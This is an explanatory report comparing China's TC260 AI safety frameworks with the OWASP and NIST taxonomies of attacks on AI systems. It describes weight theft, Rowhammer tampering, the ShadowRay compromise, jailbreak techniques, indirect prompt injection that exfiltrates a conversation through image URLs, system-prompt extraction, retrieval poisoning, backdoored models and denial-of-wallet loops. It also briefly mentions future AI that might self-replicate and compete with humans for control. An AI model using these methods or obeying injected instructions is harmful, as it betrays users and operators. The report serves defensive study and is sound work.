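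Model weights are attractive to thieves because stealing them avoids training, the most expensive part of the work. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief also escapes the owner's restrictions and monitoring. By May 2024, at least one leading model had leaked irreversibly (Meta's, in March 2023), and arguably a second, from the French company Mistral.

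The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, which helps defenders somewhat because copying them out takes time and may attract attention. Suppose a model fills 1,000 gigabytes and an intruder can send out 5 gigabytes a day. The transfer takes 200 days. If the company has a 1% chance of noticing on any given day, the intruder's chance of finishing unnoticed is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. Compressing the files to a sixteenth of their size cuts the transfer to 12.5 days and raises that chance to 88%. At a hundredth of the size, the transfer takes two days and the chance is 98%.

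Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, concluded that model weights can feasibly be compressed 16 to 100 times, which would shorten a theft from months to days. Companies usually compress models for everyday use by only about four times, because the models still have to run quickly. A thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with a little more training. Brown and colleagues compressed Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model, about 16 times and repaired it using roughly 0.01% as much text as its original training. Its accuracy on a standard exam fell by 1.6%.

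The upper figure is less certain because it rests on signs that larger models compress more easily. The times come from a calculation about a hypothetical theft in which the intruder already has access to the weights. Still, a company that relies on large file sizes for protection should probably assume that an intruder could make the files much smaller. Brown and colleagues also tested defences and favoured a hidden watermark in the weights, which takes few resources and helps an owner trace a stolen copy but does not prevent theft.

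TC260 covered a model's parameters, structures and functions in one sentence, although structures and functions are much harder to guard. An engineer can remember a model's design and take it to a new job. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), a follow-up on technical know-how, notes that some of this knowledge can leak through a short conversation or a glance at a screen. It identifies 44 routes by which know-how can leak and proposes a separate set of security levels.

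### How tampering with weights works

The simplest method is to replace the model file. Someone with write access to a company's model storage can swap in a version with a backdoor, and every copy the company then starts will have the backdoor. The company can catch this by comparing the file's digital fingerprint with the original's each time it loads the model.

That check does not help if the attacker changes the weights after they are loaded into memory. One way to do this is Rowhammer, in which a program reads certain rows of memory cells so often that the electrical disturbance flips bits in a neighbouring row. The attacker does not need permission to write to that row.

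Flipping a single bit can greatly change a number because of how computers store fractions. A common 16-bit format has one bit for the sign, five for the exponent, which sets the number's scale, and ten for its digits. Changing the first exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. In the image classifier described earlier, with 10,000 pixels and weights of 0.1 or −0.1, this flip turns a weight of 0.1 into about 6,550. The other 9,999 weights add up to less than 1,000 even if they all have the same sign, so that weight's pixel, if reasonably bright, now determines the result.

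*GPUHammer* (2025) reports the first attack of this kind on a neural network in the memory of a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most AI models. Earlier researchers had simulated such flips and found that a single flip could reduce a model's accuracy by up to 99%, and that almost half of the weights were vulnerable. The new experiment physically produced the flips on an Nvidia A6000 and also seriously reduced accuracy.

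Quantised networks take more effort to attack because they store weights as small whole numbers, so flipping a single bit can't multiply a weight by thousands. *DeepHammer* (2020) describes an attack that searches for the most damaging bits and flips a chain of them. Extra flips outside the chain reduced the damage. Both experiments aimed to make a model perform worse, which its owner would notice much sooner than a backdoor.

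### ShadowRay, an attack on computing infrastructure

TC260's infrastructure item covers malicious use of computing resources and threats that cross from one part of the infrastructure to another. A campaign made public in March 2024, six months before the framework, involved both.

It targeted Ray, open-source software that splits AI work among a cluster of machines. A user can submit any program as a job, and Ray runs it. Ray did not check who was submitting the job, so anyone who could reach a cluster's control page over the network could run their own code on the cluster. Some widely used set-up templates could leave that page open to the internet.

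Security researchers had reported this and four other flaws in late 2023. Anyscale, which maintains Ray, announced fixes for the other four in *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023), but did not accept that the missing login was a vulnerability or even a bug. It argued that Ray is meant to run any code a user submits, so the protection has to lie outside the cluster, in a firewall or a private network. It also said a built-in login might give users a false sense of security, but agreed to add one later as an extra layer.

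Because of the disagreement, the public catalogue of software flaws marked CVE-2023-48022 as "disputed", and many scanning tools skip disputed entries. According to Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised*, many companies therefore did not know they were at risk, even though the flaw had a severity score of 9.8 out of 10.

MITRE ATT&CK's *ShadowRay* (2024), an entry in a public database of attack methods, dates the campaign from September 2023 to March 2024 and lists education, cryptocurrency and biopharmaceutical organisations among the targets. The attackers mainly used the victims' GPUs to mine cryptocurrency. But Oligo Security also found that the compromised machines exposed:

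- database passwords, with which an intruder could download or encrypt whole databases
- keys for logging in to other machines and cloud services
- access tokens for OpenAI, the payment company Stripe and the messaging service Slack
- tokens for Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, that allowed their holder to overwrite a company's published models
- running AI workloads, whose models an intruder could steal or alter

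One open control page thus gave attackers the means for theft, tampering, poisoning and data leaks, which TC260 lists as separate risks.

The scale is less clear. Oligo Security reported thousands of exposed servers and hundreds of compromised clusters, and the cluster figure is the safer one. It estimated that the machines and computing power at stake were worth almost a billion dollars, but that estimate covers machines that attackers might have taken over, and Oligo sells protection against such attacks. Censys's *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (2024) reports only 315 affected hosts on 28 March. The two firms may have counted different things, since one control page can manage many machines, and some owners had presumably closed theirs after the warning.

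Anyscale attributed the break-ins to misconfigured clusters and released a tool to check whether a cluster is open to the internet. Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025), in *ShadowRay 2.0*, describe a second campaign by different attackers, who used Ray's own scheduling to spread their mining software through each cluster. They counted more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, although some were decoys and only a portion were confirmed as vulnerable or compromised. Since version 2.52.0, Ray has offered token-based login, but users have to turn it on. The US National Vulnerability Database still marks the flaw as disputed (*CVE-2023-48022 Detail*).

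The dispute over Ray also shows how hard it is to sort a case by its origin, as TC260 does. Anyscale blames operators for running their infrastructure badly, but if Ray is an execution platform with a flaw, as its critics say, the case belongs under defects and backdoors.

### A supply chain that another country can cut

In its supply-chain item, TC260 warned that "certain countries" may use "unilateral coercive measures", such as technology barriers and export restrictions, to disrupt the global AI supply chain and cut off chips, software and tools. It did not name a country, but the United States had restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Security engineers usually use "supply chain risk" differently, to mean a flaw or malicious change in something a supplier provides, as the OWASP list of 2023 did.

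A supply cut-off can keep a buyer from getting chips even if the chips are flawless and the seller is honest, so scanning software for malicious code doesn't help. TC260's broader policy chapter recommends open-source technology, joint development of chips and software, and a wider range of suppliers. These remedies can weaken component security, because each new supplier or open-source package is another possible way in for attackers. Elsewhere in the framework, TC260 tells Chinese companies to comply with export controls when they provide models and algorithms abroad.

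Framework 1.0 addresses component compromise in two entries, neither of them labeled "supply chain." The entry on defects and backdoors covers programming interfaces, libraries and toolkits. *Malicious AI Models Undermine Software Supply-Chain Security*, an article in Communications of the ACM, identifies compromised development tools, tampered libraries and pre-trained models as the main routes of attack, and explains that a malicious model can run hidden code that steals data or opens access to other systems. The first two routes fit the defects and backdoors entry well. A separate entry on model reuse, which TC260 counts as an application risk, covers flaws that a company inherits by building on someone else's model.

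### The countermeasures

An appendix pairs every risk with technical measures from the framework's fourth chapter:

| Risk | Paired technical measures |
|---|---|
| Explainability | Improve explanations of how the system works and reaches its outputs |
| Bias; robustness; stealing and tampering; adversarial attack | Follow secure development standards, remove as many flaws and biases as possible, and improve robustness |
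| Unreliable output | Both of the measures above |
| Illegal collection and use | Follow the rules on data and personal information, and respect users' legal rights |
| Improper content and poisoning | Protect intellectual property; keep out sensitive data on weapons of mass destruction and missiles; follow data security standards; use accurate and diverse data and filter out bad data; obey rules on cross-border data and exports |
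| Unregulated annotation | Use accurate and diverse data and filter out bad data |
| Leakage | Keep out the weapons data; follow data security standards |
| Defects and backdoors | Disclose how systems work and label their outputs; protect platforms that host several models |
| Computing infrastructure | Build and run computing platforms safely, without interruptions |
| Supply chain | Consider the security of chips, software, tools and data sources; track flaws and repair them |

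The framework gives one measure, secure development, for bias, robustness, theft, tampering and adversarial attacks, and it is too general to be of much use. It may prevent some flaws, but it does not specify who should be able to read the weights, how to check them for changes, or how to test a model against altered inputs. TC260 does not name adversarial training, randomised smoothing or differential privacy, all of which NIST had already discussed.

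Some pairings also look misplaced. TC260 lists labelling AI-generated output as one of the measures against defects and backdoors, but labelling a chatbot's output does nothing about a flaw in a software library. Tracking and repairing flaws would help, but that instruction is paired with the supply-chain item. TC260 placed a measure against tampering with a running model among the application risks. Anyone using the appendix as an index would miss both of these measures.

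The only advice relevant to a poisoning attack is to use good data and filter out bad data, which would not stop a clean-label attack. The infrastructure measure emphasises uninterrupted service. ShadowRay's attackers wanted the machines to keep running, so an operator could have maintained uninterrupted service while the attackers used its machines to mine cryptocurrency.

The legal measures are more specific because existing law supplies the details. DLA Piper says that Chinese data law generally requires consent, full disclosure of how a company will process personal data, and government approval before "important data" leaves the country. A foreign developer that wants to train on such data may have to keep its servers in China. The ban on sensitive weapons data is also fairly specific, though it concerns what users might learn from a model more than the model's security.

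TC260's separate guidelines for developers and users contain some of the most practical advice. Under the guidelines, developers should secure the training environment with encryption and proper network settings, test models regularly in isolated environments, and be able to restore an earlier version of a commercial product. Restoring an earlier version would let a company undo tampering if it knows which version was clean. Users in critical sectors should have strong passwords and multi-factor authentication, and service providers should report security incidents and vulnerabilities to the authorities.

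Even these guidelines include no pass marks, named tests or limits on acceptable failure. Framework 1.0 does not grade risks by severity either, as DLA Piper notes in a comparison with the EU's AI Act, although it calls for a grading system and for registering systems above a certain computing threshold. A general framework can leave such details to later technical standards, but in September 2024 a company could follow every measure in the appendix and still have no way to show that its model would withstand an attack.

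## The OWASP and NIST revisions of November 2024 and March 2025

OWASP released its second list for language models on 18 November 2024, ten weeks after TC260's first framework. By then many companies had connected models to their own documents and let the models act through tools, and most of the changes reflect that. OWASP (2024) described a process of brainstorming, voting and feedback from people who secure such applications.

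| Entry in the 2025 list | Change since 2023 |
|---|---|
| LLM01 Prompt injection | Still first |
| LLM02 Sensitive information disclosure | Up from sixth |
| LLM03 Supply chain | Up from fifth |
| LLM04 Data and model poisoning | Third in 2023, when it covered only training data |
| LLM05 Improper output handling | Second in 2023, as "insecure output handling" |
| LLM06 Excessive agency | Up from eighth, and expanded because of agents |
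| LLM07 System prompt leakage | New |
| LLM08 Vector and embedding weaknesses | New; concerns retrieval stores |
| LLM09 Misinformation | Replaces "overreliance" |
| LLM10 Unbounded consumption | Replaces "model denial of service" and adds runaway costs and model extraction |

Sensitive information disclosure rose furthest in OWASP's ranking. Tripwire, a security company, attributes this to employees typing confidential data into chatbots. But practitioners voted on the order, so it reflects their concerns rather than how often each problem occurred. OWASP also removed the separate entry for insecure plugin design and now discusses plugin permissions under excessive agency.

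### Where model theft went

The 2025 edition also removed the separate entry for model theft, as Real Python's reference article *OWASP LLM Top 10* notes, but OWASP kept part of the subject under *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*. That entry covers model extraction through a public interface, training a rival model on the original's answers, and side-channel attacks that reveal weights or design details. OWASP groups these threats with disrupting a service and running up its bills because they all exploit an application that allows too many requests. It recommends limits on requests, and also on the log-probabilities and bias setting that Carlini and colleagues had used to extract part of OpenAI's models.

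Weight theft fits badly under the new heading, "unbounded consumption", because someone who copies the files makes no requests to the model. OWASP recommends access controls on model storage, but only as the thirteenth of fifteen measures. A security team that takes the heading to be about costs could easily miss that recommendation.

### NIST's edition of March 2025

Vassilev and colleagues classified attacks on predictive and generative AI separately. The predictive AI classification keeps the evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks of the earlier edition. The generative AI classification covers supply-chain attacks, direct prompting attacks and indirect prompt injection, with a short section on agents. The new edition also has an index that gives attacks identifiers, such as NISTAML.015 for indirect prompt injection. The table leaves out the NISTAML prefix.

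| Group | Predictive AI | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Availability (.01) | Model poisoning .011, clean-label poisoning .012, data poisoning .013, energy-latency .014 | Data poisoning .013, indirect prompt injection .015, prompt injection .018 |
| Integrity (.02) | Clean-label poisoning .012, clean-label backdoor .021, evasion .022, backdoor poisoning .023, targeted poisoning .024, black-box evasion .025, model poisoning .026 | Data poisoning .013, indirect prompt injection .015, prompt injection .018, backdoor poisoning .023, targeted poisoning .024, misaligned outputs .027 |
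| Privacy (.03) | Model extraction .031, reconstruction .032, membership inference .033, property inference .034 | Indirect prompt injection .015, prompt injection .018, backdoor poisoning .023, membership inference .033, prompt extraction .035, leaks from user interactions .036, training data attacks .037, data extraction .038, compromise of connected resources .039 |
| Misuse (.04) | None | Prompt injection .018 |
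| Supply chain (.05) | Model poisoning .051 | Model poisoning .051 |

The identifiers help people refer to the same attack, but they do not match techniques one to one. Prompt injection has a single number that appears under four goals, while model poisoning has three numbers. Model extraction has a number only in the predictive column, although NIST AI 100-2 also describes it for language models. In June 2025 NIST reported an error on the first page of the index and left the correction for a future revision. Comparing lists by these numbers therefore also requires reading the descriptions.

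"Privacy" is broader here than in everyday use because it includes the secrecy of the model's weights and design. "Misuse" replaces the earlier edition's "abuse" and means getting around technical restrictions that the owner has put on a generative system. The attacker might do this with a prompt or by retraining the model until it stops refusing. By this definition, asking an unrestricted model to write malicious code is not an attack on the model.

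NIST AI 100-2 acknowledges that AI inherits ordinary software weaknesses from suppliers, but its supply-chain group covers only attacks that exploit how models learn from data. The group includes poisoned training data and poisoned models, but not the flawed software libraries that OWASP also includes.

### Why a model has no firm boundary between instructions and data

OWASP and NIST both treat prompt injection as a central problem for language models. NIST AI 100-2 attributes it to instructions and data reaching the model through the same channel.

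In the online shop example, the company instructs the assistant to answer questions about orders and never to promise a refund above $50. The model receives these instructions, known as the system prompt, together with some customer reviews and the customer's question as one sequence of tokens. It uses the whole sequence to calculate a probability for each possible next token, so a command in a review goes through the same calculation as a command from the company.

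Developers can make injection harder by putting special markers around each part and training the model to prioritize the company's instructions. But the model has only learned a tendency from examples, and an unusual input can overcome it, much as altering an image can cause a classifier to mislabel it. No separate software checks which text the model may treat as instructions.

Databases once had a similar flaw. If a shop's website pasted a customer's search words straight into a database command, the customer could type part of a command and the database would run it. Programmers can prevent this attack, called SQL injection, by sending the command and the customer's words separately, so that the database never reads the words as a command. Language models have no equivalent safeguard, and one would be hard to design without losing useful functions, because people often want a model to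 act on instructions in a document. For example, a customer might paste in a courier's email and ask for help with the steps in it.

### Direct prompt injection

In a direct attack, the attacker is the user. Someone writes in the shop's chat that the refund limit was a test, that a new policy allows $500, and that the assistant should confirm the refund. The application adds this message to the company's instructions. If agreement is a more likely continuation than refusal, the model confirms the refund. Whether the shop then loses money depends on whether the assistant can use the payment system.

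Vassilev and colleagues describe two weaknesses that attackers exploit by hand. The first is that developers train a model both to follow users' instructions and to refuse harmful ones, and these goals conflict. An attacker may tell the model to begin its answer with "Sure", forbid it to use common refusal phrases, or ask it to play a character who has no rules. The second is a gap in safety training. A model may understand a request in Base64, which encodes text as letters and digits, or in a less common language, but not have learned to refuse harmful requests in that form.

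Attackers can also automate the search. If r is the forbidden request and s is a string of characters added to it, they look for the s that maximises

P("Sure" | r + s)

which is the probability that the answer begins with agreement. With access to the weights, they can use gradients, as in evasion. Otherwise one model can write the attacks, the target can answer them, and another model can judge which answers were harmful. This needs only the ability to send queries. A further method, Crescendo, starts with harmless questions and moves towards the forbidden subject over several turns.

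NIST and OWASP define prompt injection and jailbreaking differently. NIST AI 100-2 (Vassilev et al., 2025) classifies every attack by the primary user as a "direct prompting attack", which counts as direct prompt injection only if the user's text competes with more trusted instructions, such as a system prompt. A jailbreak is a direct prompting attack that aims to get around restrictions on output. OWASP (2024) treats jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, and its definition of prompt injection does not require an attacker. In one of its examples, a company hides an instruction in a job advertisement to identify applications written with AI, and an applicant unknowingly triggers it by using a language model to improve a résumé. NIST's classification of attacks does not cover this case.

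### Indirect prompt injection

In an indirect attack, the instructions come from a third party and the user is often the victim. OWASP gives the example of a web page that makes an assistant leak a private conversation. It works as follows:

1. The attacker puts instructions on a web page, perhaps in white text on a white background.
2. A user asks the assistant to summarise the page.
3. The application copies the page's text into the prompt, including the hidden part.
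4. The model follows the hidden instructions and adds an image to its summary. The image's web address contains text from the conversation.
5. The user's software requests the image from that address, and the attacker's server records the request.

The attacker needs neither direct access to the assistant nor the user's password. The user has asked an ordinary question and may see nothing odd except a missing image. An application can block this route by refusing to load images from unknown addresses, but the model would still have followed the attacker's instructions.

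An injected instruction can also stop an assistant from using its search tool, make it recommend a fraudulent product, or make it persuade the user to reveal personal details. Researchers have described a worm that spreads as an email telling the assistant to send copies of the email to everyone in the user's contacts. An attacker can avoid simple filters by encoding the instruction or splitting it into pieces that look harmless until the model reads them together.

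Agents carry more risk because the result of each action goes into the next prompt, so one injected instruction can lead to several steps, such as opening a file, reading a password and sending it to a website. NIST AI 100-2 covers agents in about half a page and describes security research on them as at an early stage.

### How well the defences work

OWASP says it is unclear whether there is a foolproof way to prevent prompt injection. NIST AI 100-2 likewise says that current measures do not protect against every technique. These measures include training a model to rank instructions by their source, marking outside text as untrusted, filtering commands out of it, and using a second model to detect attacks. The second model is also vulnerable to attack and may fail on the same inputs as the first.

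Vassilev and colleagues also cite a theoretical finding that if a model has any chance of behaving in an undesired way, some prompt can trigger that behaviour. Training that makes the behaviour rarer without removing it therefore still leaves the model vulnerable. Rare failures matter when attackers can try again. If a defence stops 99% of attempts, and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

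*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them, but many of the original tests had used fixed sets of known attacks. The 2025 study instead adapted its attacks to each defence, using gradients, reinforcement learning, random search and a contest with more than 500 human participants. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences.

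Many defences against evasion had failed in the same way. The team could make many attempts and study the results, so the figure does not mean that nine in ten everyday injection attempts succeed. But a company should not rely on a low success rate from a test that used only old attacks.

Vassilev and colleagues are similarly cautious about other defences. Finding poisoned examples in a very large training set may be very difficult. Attackers can sometimes recover knowledge that developers tried to make a model "unlearn", and no watermark for AI-generated content works in all circumstances. Widely used machine-learning algorithms have no security proofs comparable to those that exist for some cryptographic methods under stated conditions. Most defences are used because they seem to work, and a new attack may change that. Testing before release is still worthwhile because it can make attacks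 harder, though someone with more time or luck may be able to do more than the tests indicate.

They advise designing the application on the assumption that the model will sometimes produce malicious output. At the shop, the model that reads reviews should have no access to payments, and ordinary software should enforce the refund limit. An employee could approve large refunds. An attacker might still get the assistant to write nonsense, but couldn't use it to empty the company's account.

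### System prompt leakage

OWASP's new entry on system prompts, *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, applies the same principle. It advises developers against treating the system prompt as a secret or using it as a security control. Users can often work out the prompt's rules from the assistant's responses, and they can also ask for the text. Vassilev and colleagues report that a small, fixed set of requests, such as asking a model to repeat every sentence in the conversation, extracted more than 60% of prompts for certain combinations of models and datasets.

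OWASP gives the example of a bank chatbot whose system prompt sets a daily transaction limit of $5,000. Leaking the limit is dangerous if the bank relies on the chatbot to enforce it, because a customer who knows the rule can try to persuade the chatbot to ignore it. The leak matters much less if the bank's payment software checks the amount. A password in the system prompt is more serious, since an attacker can use it elsewhere as soon as it leaks. OWASP recommends keeping passwords and permissions in systems that the model cannot read.

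Vassilev and colleagues also point out that a carefully written prompt can be a commercial secret, so its theft may hurt a company even when the prompt contains no password and isn't relied on for security. OWASP's advice protects the application but does not keep the prompt's wording from a competitor.

### How attackers use a retrieval store

The other new entry concerns retrieval stores. Many of these find relevant passages using embeddings, which are lists of numbers, or vectors, that represent the meaning of a text. Software stores a vector for each passage, then converts each incoming question into a vector and looks for the closest stored ones.

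To change an answer, an attacker has to get the malicious passage selected and make the model use it. Suppose each vector has only two numbers and a length of 1, and the software scores each match by multiplying the corresponding numbers and adding the results. A customer's question about refunds has the vector (0.6, 0.8), and the shop's real refund policy has (0.8, 0.6), so the policy scores 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. An attacker posts a review that opens with the words customers typically use to ask about refunds. Its vector is about (0.64, 0.77), and it scores about 1.00. If the software retrieves only the best match, the model doesn't receive the real policy.

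The rest of the review can then contain either a false statement ("refunds require a payment to this account") or an instruction. A false statement may work even on a model that ignores every command in a review, because the model is supposed to answer from the retrieved text. NIST AI 100-2 cites an attack called Phantom, in which a single poisoned document was enough to produce several kinds of malicious result.

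OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* also covers data leaks. If several companies share a vector store and the software does not check permissions, one company's question may retrieve another's documents. Attackers who steal vectors can convert them back into much of the original text, so vectors need as much protection as the documents themselves. OWASP recommends checking permissions at each retrieval, accepting documents only from verified sources, looking for hidden text, and keeping logs that nobody can alter.

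Some of the problems in this entry can occur without an attacker. Sources may contradict each other, or the retrieved text may make a model's answers less sympathetic. OWASP gives the example of a user overwhelmed by student debt who is told only to pay it off quickly.

OWASP's entry on retrieval stores overlaps with two others. It classes hidden instructions in a résumé as data poisoning, while LLM01 classes a tampered document in a retrieval store as prompt injection. LLM04, the poisoning entry, also covers tampering with embedding data. NIST AI 100-2 puts "knowledge base poisoning" under indirect prompt injection. Despite its name, this attack takes place after training and leaves the weights unchanged. The malicious review could therefore fall under three OWASP entries, and a company that counts incidents by category needs its own rule for such cases.

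### How a malicious model file runs code

A model file may contain instructions as well as weights. Many developers have saved models with pickle, a format for storing Python objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and one kind of instruction can call a function by name and pass it chosen values. In a legitimate file, these calls rebuild the tables of weights.

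An attacker can make the file call a function that runs commands on the computer. The commands run with the developer's permissions as soon as the developer loads the model. The file can then load good weights, so the model works normally and passes its accuracy tests.

Developers can avoid this with a format such as safetensors, which stores the numbers and a description of their layout but no instructions to run. Since January 2025, PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, has by default allowed only a restricted set of operations when loading a file. Opening unfamiliar models on an isolated computer adds protection.

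Weights stored in a safe format may still contain a backdoor, and OWASP's *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain* warns that inspecting a model's file gives little assurance about its behaviour. Descriptions published with a model do not prove where it came from, because an attacker can take over a supplier's account on a model-sharing site or create one with a similar name.

Retraining a suspect model may not remove a backdoor. NIST AI 100-2 cites experiments in which backdoors survived both later training for a particular task and additional safety training. In another attack, a model seemed harmless at full precision but became harmful after a user compressed it with a common method. Users should therefore test the compressed version, since a clean result for the original does not show that the compressed one is safe.

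OWASP's supply-chain entry best fits both the file that runs commands and the file with a backdoor. NIST's model poisoning category covers the backdoor, but the commands are closer to a conventional software attack, and NIST leaves most of those attacks to other classifications.

### How cheap requests run up large bills

A language model produces its answer one token at a time, and each token requires another round of calculation. The amount of calculation a request requires therefore depends heavily on the length of the answer, which the user can influence. Tenable's *What You Must Know About the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* points out that an attacker can ask for a minimum number of tokens.

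Suppose the shop pays $2 per million tokens the model reads and $10 per million it writes. A 50-token message costs the shop $0.0001 to read. If the message asks for a very long story and the model writes 10,000 tokens, the answer costs $0.10, a thousand times as much. A script that sends 100,000 such messages costs the shop about $10,000. Limiting answers to 500 tokens would cut the bill to about $500.

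OWASP calls this "denial of wallet". Unlike in ordinary denial of service, the system may keep running normally, because a cloud provider supplies more computing power and charges for it. An operator who watches only for slow responses could miss the attack until the bill arrives. OWASP had recommended limits on inputs and requests in 2023, and the revision also advises stopping tasks that run too long and monitoring for unusual consumption.

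Agents can multiply the cost of a single request because they often send the whole task history back to the model at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the model reads 1,000 tokens at the first step, 2,000 at the second and 100,000 at the hundredth. The total over 100 steps is 1,000 × (100 × 101)/2, or 5.05 million tokens. At the shop's prices, the input alone costs $10.10, unless the provider discounts repeated text.

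An outsider can start such a loop through indirect prompt injection. NIST AI 100-2 describes a short hidden instruction that makes a model carry out a time-consuming task before it answers. A limit on requests per user would not catch this, because the user has made only one request. The application also needs to limit the steps an agent can take or the money it can spend on each task.

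## China's second framework, September 2025

TC260 released Framework 2.0 on 15 September 2025, six months after NIST's edition. The new version kept the overall structure of the first framework, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary by a European project that follows Chinese standards. The main changes were a more detailed list of risks and a system for grading them. TC260 also rewrote the safety guidelines, which had addressed developers, service providers and users separately, to follow an AI system from development to daily use. Geopolitechs counts more than 30 measures in them.

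### What happened to the technical risks

Most of the technical risks from 2024 remained. Lin (2025), in *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*, mentions bias, robustness and adversarial attacks as technical issues, and poisoning and privacy leakage as data risks. Together with other commentaries, Lin's article gives this picture of the changes:

| Risk | Change from Framework 1.0 | Detail |
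|---|---|---|
| Explainability | Kept | Still has its own technical measures |
| Bias and discrimination | Kept | Bias that AI amplifies across society is now also a derivative risk |
| Robustness | Kept | |
| Unreliable output | Kept | Commentators call it hallucination |
| Adversarial attack | Kept | Now has a formal definition |
| Data poisoning | Kept | Now has a formal definition |
| Data leakage | Kept | |
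| Flaws in software and platforms | Apparently moved | From inherent to application risks |
| Flaws inherited from other models | Expanded | More attention to open-source models |
| Malicious models built from open ones | New | |

Of these changes, the move of software flaws from inherent risks to application risks is the least certain. Lin mentions "vulnerabilities" under application risks, and Geopolitechs also lists chip and software flaws there. But Geopolitechs attributes that arrangement to Framework 1.0, whose text treats such flaws as inherent risks, so it probably described the older edition using the newer structure. If the flaws did move, a company could count fewer inherent risks than the year before without having fixed any flaws.

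Theft and tampering attracted little comment, and neither Lin nor Sheehan and Singer discuss them. Geopolitechs lists supply-chain security next to open-source security among the governance measures, which suggests more attention to compromised components than in 2024, when the supply-chain item covered only supply cut-offs. Geopolitechs also lists adversarial training, which Framework 1.0 did not name, along with watermarks and kill switches.

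TC260 also defined some terms more exactly in Framework 2.0. Its *网络安全标准实践指南* (2026), a draft guide to securing AI applications, reprints three definitions from the framework. An adversarial attack uses inputs such as slightly altered data to make a model produce wrong output or behave wrongly. In data poisoning, an attacker alters data, or adds false or misleading data, which "pollutes" the model's probability distribution and makes the model less accurate and trustworthy. An agent is a system that can perceive its surroundings, make decisions and act towards a goal on its own.

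As in Framework 1.0, the definition of an adversarial attack is broad enough to include prompt injection but does not mention it. The definition of poisoning fits backdoors poorly, because a backdoor does not have to make a model less accurate.

TC260 also discusses retrieval in Framework 2.0, warning that a model that can search for documents might help terrorists obtain knowledge about nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. OWASP's entry on retrieval stores mostly concerns planted text and leaked documents. One of TC260's countermeasures is to exclude sensitive material from the training data, but this does not affect the documents a model can look up later.

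### How flaws spread from open models

Sheehan and Singer describe Framework 2.0 as the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open-weight models, which anyone can download and change. TC260 worries that a flaw in such a base model will pass to every product built on it. Framework 1.0 had already covered inherited flaws under model reuse. Framework 2.0 connects these flaws to open-source models, which Chinese companies had released in large numbers over the previous year.

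Developers usually adapt a base model by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little more on their own data. The spam filter from earlier shows why this may leave a flaw untouched. Suppose someone publishes a version that also counts a rare word, x₃, and gives it a large negative weight:

s = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 20x₃ − 10

If the message with two sales words and two links also contains the rare word once per hundred words, it now scores 6 + 8 − 20 − 10 = −16 and gets through. A company downloads the filter and fine-tunes it on its own email, none of which contains the word. Training adjusts each weight in proportion to its input, and x₃ is 0 in every example, so the −20 doesn't change, though the weights on sales words and links may.

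Fine-tuning often doesn't weaken a backdoor, as the experiments that NIST cites showed, but it may do so by accident because many inputs share the same weights in a neural network. Attacks developed on the open base model may also work on models derived from it.

Flaws in an open model spread more easily than repairs. If the publisher corrects the model, a company that fine-tuned the old version has to download the new one, repeat its fine-tuning and test the result. Nobody can recall the old copies, and some owners may not know which base model their supplier used.

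TC260 recommends that developers strengthen the assessment of how such flaws spread. Sheehan and Singer find this countermeasure unsatisfying. It does not specify who should test the base model or who should warn the companies that use it. The edition also warns that open models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. Testing by honest developers would not prevent that, since the criminals want the harmful behaviour.

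### Derivative risks

According to SESEC, the new third class, derivative risks, includes job losses, demand for energy and other resources, amplified bias, and threats to education and innovation. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) also reports warnings about emotional dependence on humanlike products, and about future systems that might copy themselves, acquire resources and compete with humans for control.

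Geopolitechs says that Framework 1.0 already had this class, but SESEC, Jiang and the legal scholar Wen Yuheng, in an interview carried by 杭州网, say that the second edition introduced it. Some of the subject matter is older. Sheehan and Singer quote a sentence from Framework 1.0 on how AI was changing views of employment and education, though that topic did not have its own class.

A derivative risk can arise without a flaw or an attacker. For example, a translation model can put translators out of work because it works well. Neither NIST's taxonomy nor the OWASP list has a comparable class, but some technical problems can lead to derivative risks. A developer can retrain a biased hiring model, but if most employers in a city use it, they all reject the same applicants, and a regulator would have to look at many employers to notice.

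### Five grades of risk

Framework 1.0 called for grading AI systems but didn't explain how. Framework 2.0 has five grades, which SESEC translates as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. The grade depends on where people use the system, how intelligent it is, and how many people it reaches.

Suppose the online shop's assistant answers delivery questions for 200 customers a day, while a bank uses the same model to approve loans for millions of people without a human check. The model may be equally easy to manipulate in both cases, but the bank's system should get a higher grade because more depends on its decisions and it reaches far more people.

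The framework gives no formula for applying the factors. Sheehan and Singer call the system high-level and a little bureaucratic, and point out that TC260 left regulators in each sector to adapt it. A bank regulator and a hospital regulator could therefore grade similar systems differently until more detailed standards specify how to grade them.

The grades are also little help in deciding which flaw to fix first. They apply to how a system is used, whereas the 9.8 score for the missing login in Ray applied to the flaw itself and was the same for every owner. A bank that finds ten flaws in one high-grade system would need both kinds of rating.

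### Why TC260 changed the framework

Sheehan and Singer attribute the changes to a year of advances in AI, particularly the spread of open-source models and the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. The framework's preface, as Jiang reports it, supports this by describing progress as "beyond expectation" and mentioning both developments. Geopolitechs adds the growth of agents and progress on brain-computer interfaces.

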